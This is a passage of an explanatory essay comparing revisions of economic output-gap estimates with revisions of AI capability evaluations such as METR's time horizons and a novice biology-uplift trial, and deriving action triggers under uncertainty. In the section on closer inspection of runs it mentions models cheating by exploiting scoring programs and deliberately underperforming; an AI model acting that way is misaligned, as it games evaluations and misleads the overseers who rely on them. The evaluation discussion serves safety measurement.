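In the euro area the errors mostly went the same way. Kangur, Kirabaeva and colleagues (2019), in *How Informative Are Real Time Output Gap Estimates in Europe?*, found that IMF staff's real-time estimates of the output gap for several large countries averaged close to −2 per cent over 1994 to 2017, and that later estimates largely removed this slack. An economy should not spend two decades 2 per cent below a level that it can sustain, so the average itself suggested that the estimates were biased. Data revisions played only a minor role. Over-optimistic growth forecasts lowered the estimated gap by about 0.7 percentage points. The staff's judgement, meaning whatever they added to a standard statistical model, increased the bias by lowering the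 estimate almost another point.

### The inflation of the 1970s

US inflation rose from a little over 1 per cent in 1964 to more than 14 per cent in 1980, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Great Inflation* (2024). Taylor used revised data for the 1970s and found that the Federal Reserve had consistently kept its interest rate below the one his formula gave, which suggested that following the formula would have prevented the inflation. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, repeated the exercise with the figures the US government had published at the time, and the formula gave rates close to those the Federal Reserve had set.

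Most of the difference came from the output gap. Official estimates overstated the slack in the economy by about 2 points in 1969 and by more than 10 points in 1975. The Council of Economic Advisers, which produced them for the president, had assumed that sustainable output would grow by about 4 per cent a year, as actual output had in the 1950s and 1960s. Growth from 1970 to 1998 averaged 2.8 per cent. Overestimating trend growth by one point a year puts the level of sustainable output about five points too high after five years. The Council lowered its assumption in steps, reaching 3 per cent in 1979, but each step came late. It had also assumed a u* of 4 per cent, which later official estimates put at about 6. Data corrections mattered more here than in most of the period, and could account for as much as 5 points of the error in 1975.

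The mistake affected policy votes. In August 1970, with inflation still above 4 per cent, the Federal Reserve's policy committee eased further after splitting evenly over whether to do so. One governor argued for easing because the staff's projections implied that output would be 5.5 to 6 per cent below potential by the following spring.

Taylor's formula shows how much inflation a lasting error of this kind can produce. For inflation to hold steady, the real interest rate has to equal r*, so the formula's last two terms must cancel:

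0.5 × (inflation − target) = −0.5 × (perceived output gap)

If the committee believes the gap is −6 when it is zero, inflation settles 6 points above the target, at 8 per cent instead of 2. Orphanides points out that two leading policymakers later admitted to such a mistake. Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve for most of the 1970s, cited the rise in the natural rate of unemployment and the slowdown in productivity. Herbert Stein, a member and later chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), called the belief in a 4 per cent natural rate "the most serious error of the Nixon CEA". In *The quest for prosperity without inflation*, Orphanides identified policymakers' misjudgement of the economy's capacity as the primary underlying cause of the inflation.

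Other economists blame the way the Federal Reserve reacted to inflation. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated that before 1979 it raised its interest rate by less than one point for each extra point of expected inflation. The real rate then falls as inflation rises, and inflation can get out of control even if the committee knows the output gap exactly. Orphanides's earlier paper gives a reason for caution about such estimates, which depend heavily on the data the researcher assumes the committee was using. For 1987 to 1992, revised data implied that the Federal Reserve had changed its rate by about 1.5 points for each point of inflation. With real-time figures for the current quarter, the estimated response could have been zero, and with the staff's forecasts for three or four quarters ahead it was again near 1.5.

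A third explanation is that policymakers had the wrong theory. Nelson (2005) argues that they did not regard inflation as a monetary problem, so they had little reason to fight it with interest rates. He tested the rival explanations against the policymakers' own statements and the experience of countries other than the United States. The only other explanation to pass was mismeasurement of the output gap, which he treats as a supplement to his own.

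Two further facts count against mismeasurement as a complete explanation. Long-run inflation expectations rose fastest in the late 1960s and the late 1970s, but the error in the output gap estimate was largest in between. West Germany also misjudged its output gap about as badly in the 1970s, but suffered less damage because its central bank had a strategy explicitly aimed at controlling inflation, as an article by the European Central Bank (ECB, 2010) describes. US inflation probably would not have risen as far as it did without a large error in the estimate. But the harm from that error depended on how heavily policy relied on the estimate, so economists later designed rules that rely on it less.

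### When the Federal Reserve distrusted its estimate

In the late 1990s the error was in the opposite direction. US unemployment fell below 5 per cent in 1997 and reached about 4 per cent in 2000, below the lower bound of Staiger and colleagues' interval for 1990. If u* had still been 6.2 per cent, the economy would have been badly overheated, and a committee that trusted that figure would have raised interest rates sharply. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, suspected that new technology was raising productivity faster than the statistics showed. Inflation was not rising as the standard estimates implied it should, and the Federal Reserve did not begin a sustained series of rate increases until mid-1999.

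Later estimates supported him. In 2012 the Federal Reserve's staff raised their estimates of the economy's sustainable output for 1994 to 2000, according to *The Federal Reserve's Output Gap* (Quast and Wolters, 2023). The revised estimates showed less overheating than the earlier ones.

Distrusting the estimate would have helped in both decades, but it would have meant higher interest rates in the 1970s and lower ones in the 1990s. Doubting an estimate does not show which way it is wrong. Greenspan could also look at inflation, which was low. The committee of August 1970 could too, but it saw inflation above 4 per cent in an economy that supposedly had plenty of slack.

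### Whether newer methods do better

The Federal Reserve staff's real-time estimates of the output gap improved after the early 1990s in that they no longer overestimated slack by 2 points on average, but their reliability did not otherwise clearly change. Edge and Rudd (2016) compared the real-time estimates with the staff's estimates from about two years after each period ended. The typical revision fell from 2.8 points for 1980 to 1992 to 0.8 points for 1994 to 2006, which suggested a large improvement. Quast and Wolters compared the same real-time estimates with the staff's estimates from December 2016, and the typical revision for the later period rose to 1.3 points, nearly as large as the variation in the gap itself.

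The staff's estimates changed most after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, when economists rethought their models. Some of these revisions altered figures from up to two decades earlier, so a recent estimate may look reliable only because nobody has yet had a reason to revise it.

Better use of data has made real-time estimates somewhat more reliable. Barbarino, Berge and colleagues (2020), in *Which Output Gap Estimates Are Stable in Real Time and Why?*, compared eleven statistical models on US data from 1965 to 2018. Adding unemployment to a model based on output alone reduced the typical revision from 2.8 points to 1.6, and raised the share of quarters in which the real-time and final gaps had the same sign from 65 to 81 per cent. Unemployment helps because it adds information about the latest quarter, for which output alone is a poor guide to the trend. No model was best by every measure.

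Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, an August 2026 essay by the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, covers 111 quarters of US estimates of economic slack from 1993 to 2026. The average revision, ignoring its direction, was 1.2 points, and in 21 quarters the real-time estimate had the wrong sign. From 2002 to 2014 every real-time estimate overstated slack, by 1.5 points on average. The estimates then understated slack for five years before overstating it again. In 2021, as inflation rose sharply, they showed slack in an economy that was already overheating. The errors ran in one direction for years at a time, but a committee that corrected for the previous decade's bias would have adjusted the wrong way when the direction changed.

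### AI and the natural rates

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz expect AI to make these estimates less accurate. If AI raises capacity only once, the usual statistical methods will eventually catch up. If it changes the growth rate of productivity, they may lag for years, as they did in the 1970s. Faster productivity growth would leave estimates of sustainable output too low, and the Federal Reserve might raise rates to restrain a sustainable expansion. If AI falls short of expectations after an investment boom, the estimates would be too high and policy too loose. Unemployment may not help distinguish these cases, because economists in a survey cited in the essay expected it to differ little between slow and rapid AI progress.

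Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, raised similar concerns in a paper that Axios covered in *Why AI makes central banking tougher* in July 2026. AI increases demand now, as companies build data centres and rising share prices encourage people to spend, and it may increase supply later. Some of these changes will be temporary and others permanent, which makes it hard to know where r* and u* are heading. The Federal Reserve has set up a group to study the effects on productivity and jobs, which is due to reach conclusions by the end of 2026. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz want the central bank to publish the history of past revisions next to each new estimate, including the periods when estimates had the wrong sign.

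## How estimates of AI capability get revised

METR's series of time horizons, which began in March 2025, is the nearest thing AI has to a history of revised estimates. The series is short and mostly about software. But METR has changed both the tasks and the calculation, and it still displays the old figures alongside the new ones, so anyone can see how the estimate for a particular model changed.

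A revision is a new estimate for a model that evaluators have already tested. A higher score for a newer model is progress rather than a revision. The new estimate may differ from the first because evaluators corrected or replaced the tasks, changed the statistical method, improved their elicitation, or gave the model new tools. It may also come from a slow study that began when the model was new and was completed only later.

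New tools can make a model more capable, so the first estimate may have been right at the time. A safety framework should usually count the gain anyway, since an attacker with access to the model will use whatever tools are available.

### New tasks

METR's original paper, since retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tasks that determined the estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and models were increasingly able to complete them. On 29 January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. METR had added longer tasks, dropped some flawed ones and switched to different software for running the tests, so any change in the estimates may not be due only to the revised set of tasks.

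| Model | 50% horizon, version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 9 min | 4 min | −55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 30 min | 20 min | −33% |
| o1 | 41 min | 38 min | −7% |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% |

METR estimated the time horizons of fifteen models under both versions. The estimates fell for all nine models released by the end of 2024 and rose for all six released in 2025. This made the trend steeper, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 16, which is four doublings, would take about 22 months on the old estimate and 17 on the new one. As with the Council of Economic Advisers' growth assumption in the 1970s, an error in the trend does more harm the further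 ahead people plan.

Errors in test questions can hold scores down. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test in which about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain mistakes. A model cannot legitimately score much above 93 per cent, and leading models have been close to that limit since 2024. Correcting the questions would raise all their scores.

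### A corrected calculation

Until 3 March 2026, the program that fits METR's success curves penalised steep curves, which METR describes as a modelling mistake. Most of the data for a strong model come from tasks it usually passes, so the program has to extend the curve to find the model's 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. A shallower curve gives a longer horizon. If a model passes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, its horizon is 4 hours with a slope of 1 and just over 7 hours with a slope of 0.7.

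Removing the penalty lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which had risen from 289 to 320 minutes in January, fell to 293. These revisions are much smaller than the width of METR's original interval for the model, which ran from under 2 hours to over 20. Successive estimates can agree closely because they share most of their tasks and assumptions, so a small revision is poor evidence that the estimate was accurate.

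Claude Opus 4.6 moved further, and METR's own checks show how much further it could have gone.

| Basis of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First published figure, February 2026 | about 14.5 hours |
| Penalty removed, March 2026 | 12 hours |
| Penalty removed, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Penalty removed, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Penalty removed, private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

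The private-task figure leaves out the roughly 15 per cent of tasks that are publicly available. Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public tasks that involve optimising AI systems. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on them, and Anthropic said it had not. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can change the result substantially.

The adjustment for task lengths corrects for errors in estimating how long tasks take people. METR found that 80 per cent of individual timed attempts by people fell within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80 per cent of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest are likely to include many whose lengths are overestimated, because an overestimate makes a task more likely to be recorded as one of the longest. These overestimates inflate the horizons of the best models. METR considers the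 size of the correction very uncertain.

An outside analyst found an error that may work in the opposite direction. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded at a task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that including those who tried and failed raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because most of these errors move all the models' horizons together. That is reassuring for anyone forecasting the pace of progress, but less so for a company that must decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

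Changing the shape of the curve affects some models much more than others. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and their estimates predicted held-out results better than the standard method did. The estimates changed substantially for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some fell outside METR's original 95 per cent intervals. Those intervals came from resampling the tasks and attempts, so they did not account for error in the shape of the curve.

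### When the test runs out of hard tasks

METR's error bars used to span about a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.6, the central estimate was 12 hours, and Lee reports that the interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The lower end is a little under half the central estimate, but the upper end is more than five times as high as that estimate because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours that the model could fail. Before the March correction, the upper end was 98 hours, according to the newsletter Natural20. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the original estimate to 8 hours or 20.

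More attempts at the same tasks would not have helped much. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, a model's runs on a given task would all have had the same result about 60 per cent of the time, but they did so 83 per cent of the time. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so an eighth attempt adds little information, much as an eighth quarterly reading of the output gap adds little to the seventh.

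In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the series, but could say only that its horizon was probably at least 16 hours. For the previous strongest model, it had given an estimate with wide error bars. METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the day it added Mythos Preview. It could still put the model's 80 per cent horizon at about 3 hours, because it had many tasks of around that length.

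Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but calibrating them is expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks off their jobs to try. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

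Open-ended tasks also need human judges, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a research idea is good. Models kept improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check. But when asked to design new evaluations for METR, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where software can recognise them, and nobody yet knows how far the resulting gains carry over to work that depends on judgement. A horizon measured on checkable tasks may therefore overstate how much of AI research a model could take over, by an amount that could differ between models.

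### Better elicitation and new tools

Before a full evaluation, METR tries a model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that gives it tools and manages its steps (the "scaffold"), and fixes failures caused by the setup. It also checks whether the model was allowed enough computation to finish. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. After release, thousands of users may spend months finding better ways to use the same model.

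METR's equation shows how much that could matter. With a slope of 1, anything that doubles a model's odds of success also doubles its horizon. If a model completes half of all five-hour tasks, and better tools let it complete two-thirds of them, its horizon rises from 5 hours to 10. At the pace estimated in January, the frontier horizon takes about four months to double. METR's series does not show how large such gains have been in practice. It records when METR added each model and when it changed the method for all of them, but not how an old model performs a year later with the best tools then available.

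Closer inspection of the runs can also lower or raise an estimate. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for runs in which a model cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring program, and rescores them. The model's estimated horizon goes down if reviewers later discover a form of cheating they had missed, and up if they discover that the model deliberately underperformed. METR has been improving its detection of both.

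### The zone of ambiguity in biology

Time horizons provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was in a "zone of ambiguity" on that threshold. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high.

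Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous when models that are not dangerous also pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a model above the danger level passes the quick tests 99 per cent of the time, and a capable model below it passes 90 per cent of the time. Someone who initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is above the danger level should raise that estimate only to 52 per cent if it passes, but lower it to 9 per cent if it fails. The tests were useful while models were failing them, because a failure was strong evidence that a model was below the danger level.

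Anthropic looked for stronger evidence in laboratory trials, including a large one that it supported. The results were also ambiguous, and the trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

### A trial with 153 novices

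*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless stand-in and told participants what to achieve but not how. The people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

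The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759). A larger share of people succeeded at growing cells with AI (69 per cent) than without it (55 per cent), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

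With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they observed without AI, doubling the odds would have raised completion from about 6.6 to 12.4 per cent, and the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting that. When they pooled all five tasks in a post hoc statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a very large benefit from those models is unlikely.

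The step-level results are less reassuring than the headline result. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. Small gains at each step can greatly increase the share of people who finish the whole procedure. If a procedure has five steps and a novice has a 0.55 probability of completing each one, about 5 per cent of novices finish. If that probability rises to 0.7, about 17 per cent finish.

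The participants' difficulties suggest where later models might help more. The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Better models would make fewer mistakes, and users with more practice would get more out of them. The trial measured what untrained people got from the models that summer, not the most that anyone could have got.

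The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. When the trial began, participants had models such as o3, whose time horizon on software tasks METR puts at about 2 hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours, in the same month as the paper. The comparison gives some idea of how much the best models improved between the start of the trial and publication, though software skill is a poor proxy for help in a laboratory.

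A null result like this one doesn't limit how capable a later model could be. A positive result would have carried over better, because a later model is likely to be at least as helpful as its predecessor when developers leave the filters off. Slow trials can therefore establish that a danger has arrived, but they are badly suited to ruling it out. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. The result does carry over as a reason for caution about the quick tests, since models that outperformed experts on biology benchmarks gave novices at most a modest advantage in the lab. Even that lesson may weaken as models and their users improve.

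METR had a different problem with a slow study, because developers' reliance on AI made its effect harder to measure. Its trial of early-2025 models had found that AI slowed experienced software developers down. In a follow-up with later models, some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they did not want to work without AI on tasks they expected it to speed up. This removed many of the cases where AI helped most, and METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggested. By then many developers were also running several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was no longer a good measure of how much AI sped up their work.

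### Whether the revisions run upward

The documented revisions are mixed, although there is good reason to expect upward ones. Testers can easily miss an ability that a model has, and they will rarely credit it with one it lacks unless it cheats or gets lucky. The new tasks in January lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, while the corrected calculation in March lowered the estimates for the newest. The results of the novice trial were also below expectations. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, against 12 per cent of the others.

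These cases are too few to show whether estimates are revised upward more often than downward. A change of method shifts every model's estimate at once, so January's fifteen revisions are closer to one observation than to fifteen. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely, five independent episodes would all go upward about 3 per cent of the time. Even a perfectly one-sided record would therefore need about five episodes to make chance an implausible explanation, and METR's series has had two clear episodes since it began. The cases are also unrepresentative, because most come from evaluators reworking their own tasks and statistics, which can push an estimate either way. Better elicitation and new tools should push estimates up, but measuring their effect requires running old models again.

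METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so Nguyen and Fithian, as well as ErnestScribbler, could re-estimate the horizons without running any models. A full record of vintages would add the tools, computing budget and task list behind each estimate, and would keep every superseded figure with its date and interval. It would also cover models that METR skipped, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which had no published horizon in May.

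An evaluator could learn about elicitation by keeping a small panel of old models and testing them every six months with the best current tools, on the same tasks as at release. Changing one factor at a time, as Orphanides and van Norden did for the output gap, would separate the effect of the tools from those of the tasks and the statistics. Developers would have to keep the old models available. In biology, a new trial with novices could give one group the models of mid-2025 and another the latest ones, to avoid mistaking differences between students in separate trials for differences between generations of AI.

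## How strongly and how early to act on an uncertain estimate

A committee that knows its estimate may be badly wrong still has to decide how to act. It can follow the estimate in full, hold back because of the doubt, or act more forcefully in case the situation is worse than estimated. Each can be right, depending on what the committee is unsure about and whether errors in both directions are equally harmful.

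### When doubt changes nothing

Suppose a central bank wants to close a gap, and each unit of policy removes exactly one unit of it. The bank's best estimate of the gap is 10, with an error whose standard deviation is 3. If the loss is the square of whatever gap remains, a policy move of size u has an expected loss of:

(10 − u)² + 9

The 9 is the same whatever the bank does, so the best move is 10, as it would be if the bank knew the gap exactly. The uncertainty makes the bank worse off but does not change its decision, a result economists call certainty equivalence.

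Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved the general version of certainty equivalence in the 1950s. Hansen and Sargent (2004) list its assumptions in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*: the loss is quadratic, the economy responds linearly, the shocks are normally distributed, and the policymaker knows the model. The policymaker can then solve the problem in two steps, first working out the best policy as though the future were known, then replacing the unknown values with the best forecasts of them.

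The best estimate is the average of the possible values given all the evidence, and it can be far from the latest reading. If the bank expected a gap of zero, give or take 3, and a new indicator with the same margin of error reads 10, the best estimate is 5. A bank that acts fully on that estimate is therefore responding to only half of what the indicator shows.

### Doubt about the remedy

In 1967 the economist William Brainard asked what changes when the bank is unsure how well its own instrument works. Let y be the gap, and let each unit of policy remove a units of it, where a has an average of ā and a standard deviation of σ. The expected loss becomes:

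(y − āu)² + σ²u²

The second term grows with the size of the move, because a larger dose of an unpredictable instrument makes the outcome less predictable. The expected loss is smallest when:

u = āy / (ā² + σ²)

With ā = 1, σ = 0.5 and a gap of 10, the best move is 8. A move of 10 would close the gap on average, but its expected loss is 25, all of it from the unpredictable effect. A move of 8 leaves an average gap of 2 and has an expected loss of 20, with 4 from the remaining gap and 16 from the unpredictable effect. In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, a speech he gave as chair of the Federal Reserve, Powell (2018) compared this to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose strength is unknown.

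Barlevy points out in *Policymaking under uncertainty* (2009) that people often cite Brainard's result as a general rule for coping with uncertainty, although Brainard did not offer it as one. The result depends on the risk from a bank's instrument being zero when the bank does nothing and growing the more the bank does.

Too large a change in interest rates can push the economy past its target, but most AI safeguards cannot overshoot in this way. Extra filtering, for example, cannot push the risk of a biological attack below zero. Suppose a developer wants at most 1 per cent of dangerous requests to get through, and installs independent filters that each stop 80 per cent of whatever reaches them. Three filters let through 0.8 per cent. Now suppose the filters either all stop 70 per cent or all stop 90 per cent, and the developer thinks the two equally likely. Three filters would then let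 through 1.4 per cent on average, so the uncertainty means the developer needs a fourth.

A unilateral halt to development is closer to Brainard's problem, because it could make matters worse if a less careful rival took the lead. Its value depends more on a guess about rivals the longer it lasts.

### Planning for the worst case

Brainard's bank could attach probabilities to the possible effects of its instrument. A policymaker who cannot do this can choose the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed this approach for economics, drawing on methods that engineers use to design control systems. The policymaker keeps a set of models close to the preferred one, and chooses a policy as though an opponent would then pick the model in which that policy does worst. Hansen and Sargent show that this amounts to solving the original optimisation problem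 with deliberately pessimistic forecasts.

Barlevy applies worst-case reasoning to Brainard's own problem. The policymaker knows only the range within which the instrument's effect lies. As long as the whole range is positive, the best move is the gap divided by the midpoint of the range, which makes the loss equally bad at both ends. If the range includes negative values, so that the instrument might do the opposite of what the policymaker intends, the best move is zero. For a gap of 10:

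| Possible effect of one unit of policy | Move with the least bad worst case |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.4 to 1.2 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 8.3 |
| 0.01 to 1.99 | 10 |
| −0.01 to 2.01 | 0 |

Worst-case planning doesn't always mean stronger action. A policymaker who mainly fears that the instrument is weak, as in the second row, should act more forcefully, while one who mainly fears that it is too strong, as in the third, should hold back.

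The last two rows show a weakness of the method. Their ranges are almost identical, but the recommended move falls from 10 to zero. Under either range, the two moves have nearly the same worst-case loss. The policymaker also has to decide which possibilities to include in the range, and Barlevy accepts that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

Studies of monetary policy have usually found that planning for the worst case leads a central bank to act more aggressively. Onatski and Stock (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model of the U.S. Economy*, found that the worst-case policy was in most cases more aggressive than the best policy for a bank that trusted its model.

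Stronger action makes particular sense when a problem may perpetuate itself. Suppose 90 per cent of any excess inflation carries over from one quarter to the next, so that 35 per cent of it remains after ten quarters. If the carry-over might equally well be 80 or 100 per cent, the average amount remaining is 55 per cent, because the bad case raises the amount by more than the good case lowers it. In *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, a speech he gave as vice chair of the Federal Reserve, Jefferson (2024) explained that weighing probabilities and planning for the worst tend to lead to the same advice under this kind of uncertainty. Both call for a central bank to act more strongly than it would if it were sure how persistent inflation is.

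### Mild near the estimate, strong far from it

Laurence Meyer was a governor of the Federal Reserve in the late 1990s, when unemployment fell well below earlier estimates of u*. He suggested that policymakers respond mildly while unemployment is close to their estimate, and return to a strong response once it has fallen so far that they can be confident it is below u*. Meyer, Swanson and Wieland turned this idea into a formal rule in *NAIRU Uncertainty and Nonlinear Policy Rules* (2001).

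They drop the usual assumption that policymakers' beliefs about u* form a bell curve. In one version, policymakers think u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 6 per cent and cannot lie outside that range. An unexpected fall in unemployment may mean that the economy is overheating or that u* is lower than they thought. When unemployment is near 5 per cent, policymakers readily lower their estimate of u*. When it is near 4 per cent, they have no room left to lower the estimate, so they interpret any further fall as overheating.

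Suppose unemployment comes in 0.2 points below expectations while inflation is as expected. Under the simplified rule that Meyer and his co-authors tested, policymakers who have not yet revised their original estimate of u* cut it by 0.23 points. The gap they perceive between unemployment and u* hardly changes, so they barely change the interest rate. If they have already revised the estimate by a full point, the same surprise lowers it by only about 0.01 points, and they treat nearly all of the 0.2 points as overheating. A conventional rule would cut the estimate by 0.1 points in both cases.

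Meyer and colleagues simulated two small models of the economy, with 10,000 runs for each possible true value of u*. The new rule performed better than the conventional one when the true value was far from 5 per cent, because policymakers found that value faster. It performed worse when the true value was close to 5 per cent, because policymakers reacted to temporary noise. The researchers call the results suggestive and preliminary.

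These policymakers still act fully on their best estimate, in line with certainty equivalence. Their mild response comes entirely from how they revise that estimate, and it suits them because their loss function penalizes unemployment above and below u* equally. A company that cannot tell whether its model is just above or just below the danger level should not copy this mild response unless overestimating and underestimating the danger would do about the same harm.

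### When caution costs more

In the late 1990s Greenspan repeatedly asked his committee to wait one more meeting before raising rates. A mistaken delay was unlikely to do lasting damage, because by then people had come to expect that inflation would stay under control.

Powell identified two situations in which doing too little does more damage than doing too much. One is when there is a threat of severe harm, such as a financial crisis or a long period with interest rates stuck near zero. The other is when the public is starting to lose faith in the inflation target, because a weak response can speed up that loss.

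The right approach can change quickly, as it did in 2008. The Federal Reserve had been cutting rates since September 2007, but it paused in June 2008 because inflation was well above 2 per cent and rising. When the financial crisis worsened in September, it soon cut its rate almost to zero. Jefferson adds that the committee had another reason to act quickly, because once the rate reached zero it would have little left to cut if the economy got worse.

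Capability thresholds exist to prevent severe and possibly irreversible harm, so Powell's first exception fits them better than Brainard's advice to respond less strongly under uncertainty. But a safety panel also needs to know how much evidence should be enough to act.

### Deriving a trigger from two costs

Most capability thresholds call for a yes-or-no decision, which makes the mathematics simple. Let p be the probability that a model has reached the danger level, C the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of a missed crossing. A company that adds safeguards wastes C if the model is in fact below the danger level, so its expected cost is C(1 − p). A company that does nothing has an expected cost of Lp. Acting is at least as good as waiting when C(1 − p) ≤ Lp, or:

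p ≥ C / (C + L)

This is a standard result in decision theory. L is only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, so L is half as large for safeguards that would stop half the attacks as for safeguards that would stop them all.

Suppose the danger level is 100 on a capability scale, C is 1 and L is 19. The company should act once the probability that the model has reached 100 is 1/20, or 5 per cent. If the true capability is normally distributed around the estimate with a standard error of 5, this happens when the estimate is 91.8, which is 1.645 standard errors below 100. If the measurement is less precise, with a standard error of 10, the company should act earlier, when the estimate reaches 83.6.

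| Cost of a missed crossing, relative to a false alarm | Probability at which to act | Trigger, standard error 5 | Trigger, standard error 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 20% | 95.8 | 91.6 |
| 19 | 5% | 91.8 | 83.6 |
| 99 | 1% | 88.4 | 76.7 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 84.5 | 69.1 |

If a false alarm and a missed crossing are equally harmful, as in the first row, the company acts on its best estimate and can ignore the size of the error, which is certainty equivalence again. If a false alarm were 19 times as harmful as a missed crossing, the trigger would be 108.2 with a standard error of 5, and a larger standard error would delay action further. The safety margin is justified only if missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm.

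The margin covers only errors whose direction testers can't predict. If they know they usually underestimate a model's ability by about 5 points, they should add 5 points to the estimate before comparing it with the trigger.

Each response can have its own trigger. With L at 19 and a standard error of 5, a light measure that causes a loss of 0.1 if it proves unnecessary is worth taking once the estimate reaches 87.2, while a halt that causes a loss of 10 is worth it only from 98.0. These figures assume that each would prevent the same harm. If the lighter measure already prevents most of it, the trigger for the halt is higher still. OpenAI started with a lighter measure for Astra, extending its monitoring before it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

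According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), several companies have tiers of this kind, which trigger action well before the risk becomes intolerable. The Forum acknowledges that it is still unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold.

To use the formula, a panel needs a value for p. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating risk with Bayesian networks. Analysts draw a diagram of linked factors, such as how convincing a model's phishing messages are and how often people fall for them, and give each factor probabilities that depend on the factors leading to it. When new evidence arrives, they update the whole network. This method forces a panel to write down its uncertainty, but the estimate is only as reliable as the probabilities analysts enter,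 and for biological weapons many of those would be guesses.

Even a rough p can show whether a test is worth running. In the earlier example of the quick biology tests, someone who began at 50 per cent stayed above 5 per cent whether the model passed or failed. With these costs, the company should then add safeguards whatever the result, so the test cannot affect the decision. For someone who began at 20 per cent, a failure by the model would lower the probability to 2.4 per cent, and the company could reasonably hold off on adding them.

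### Buffers and precaution in practice

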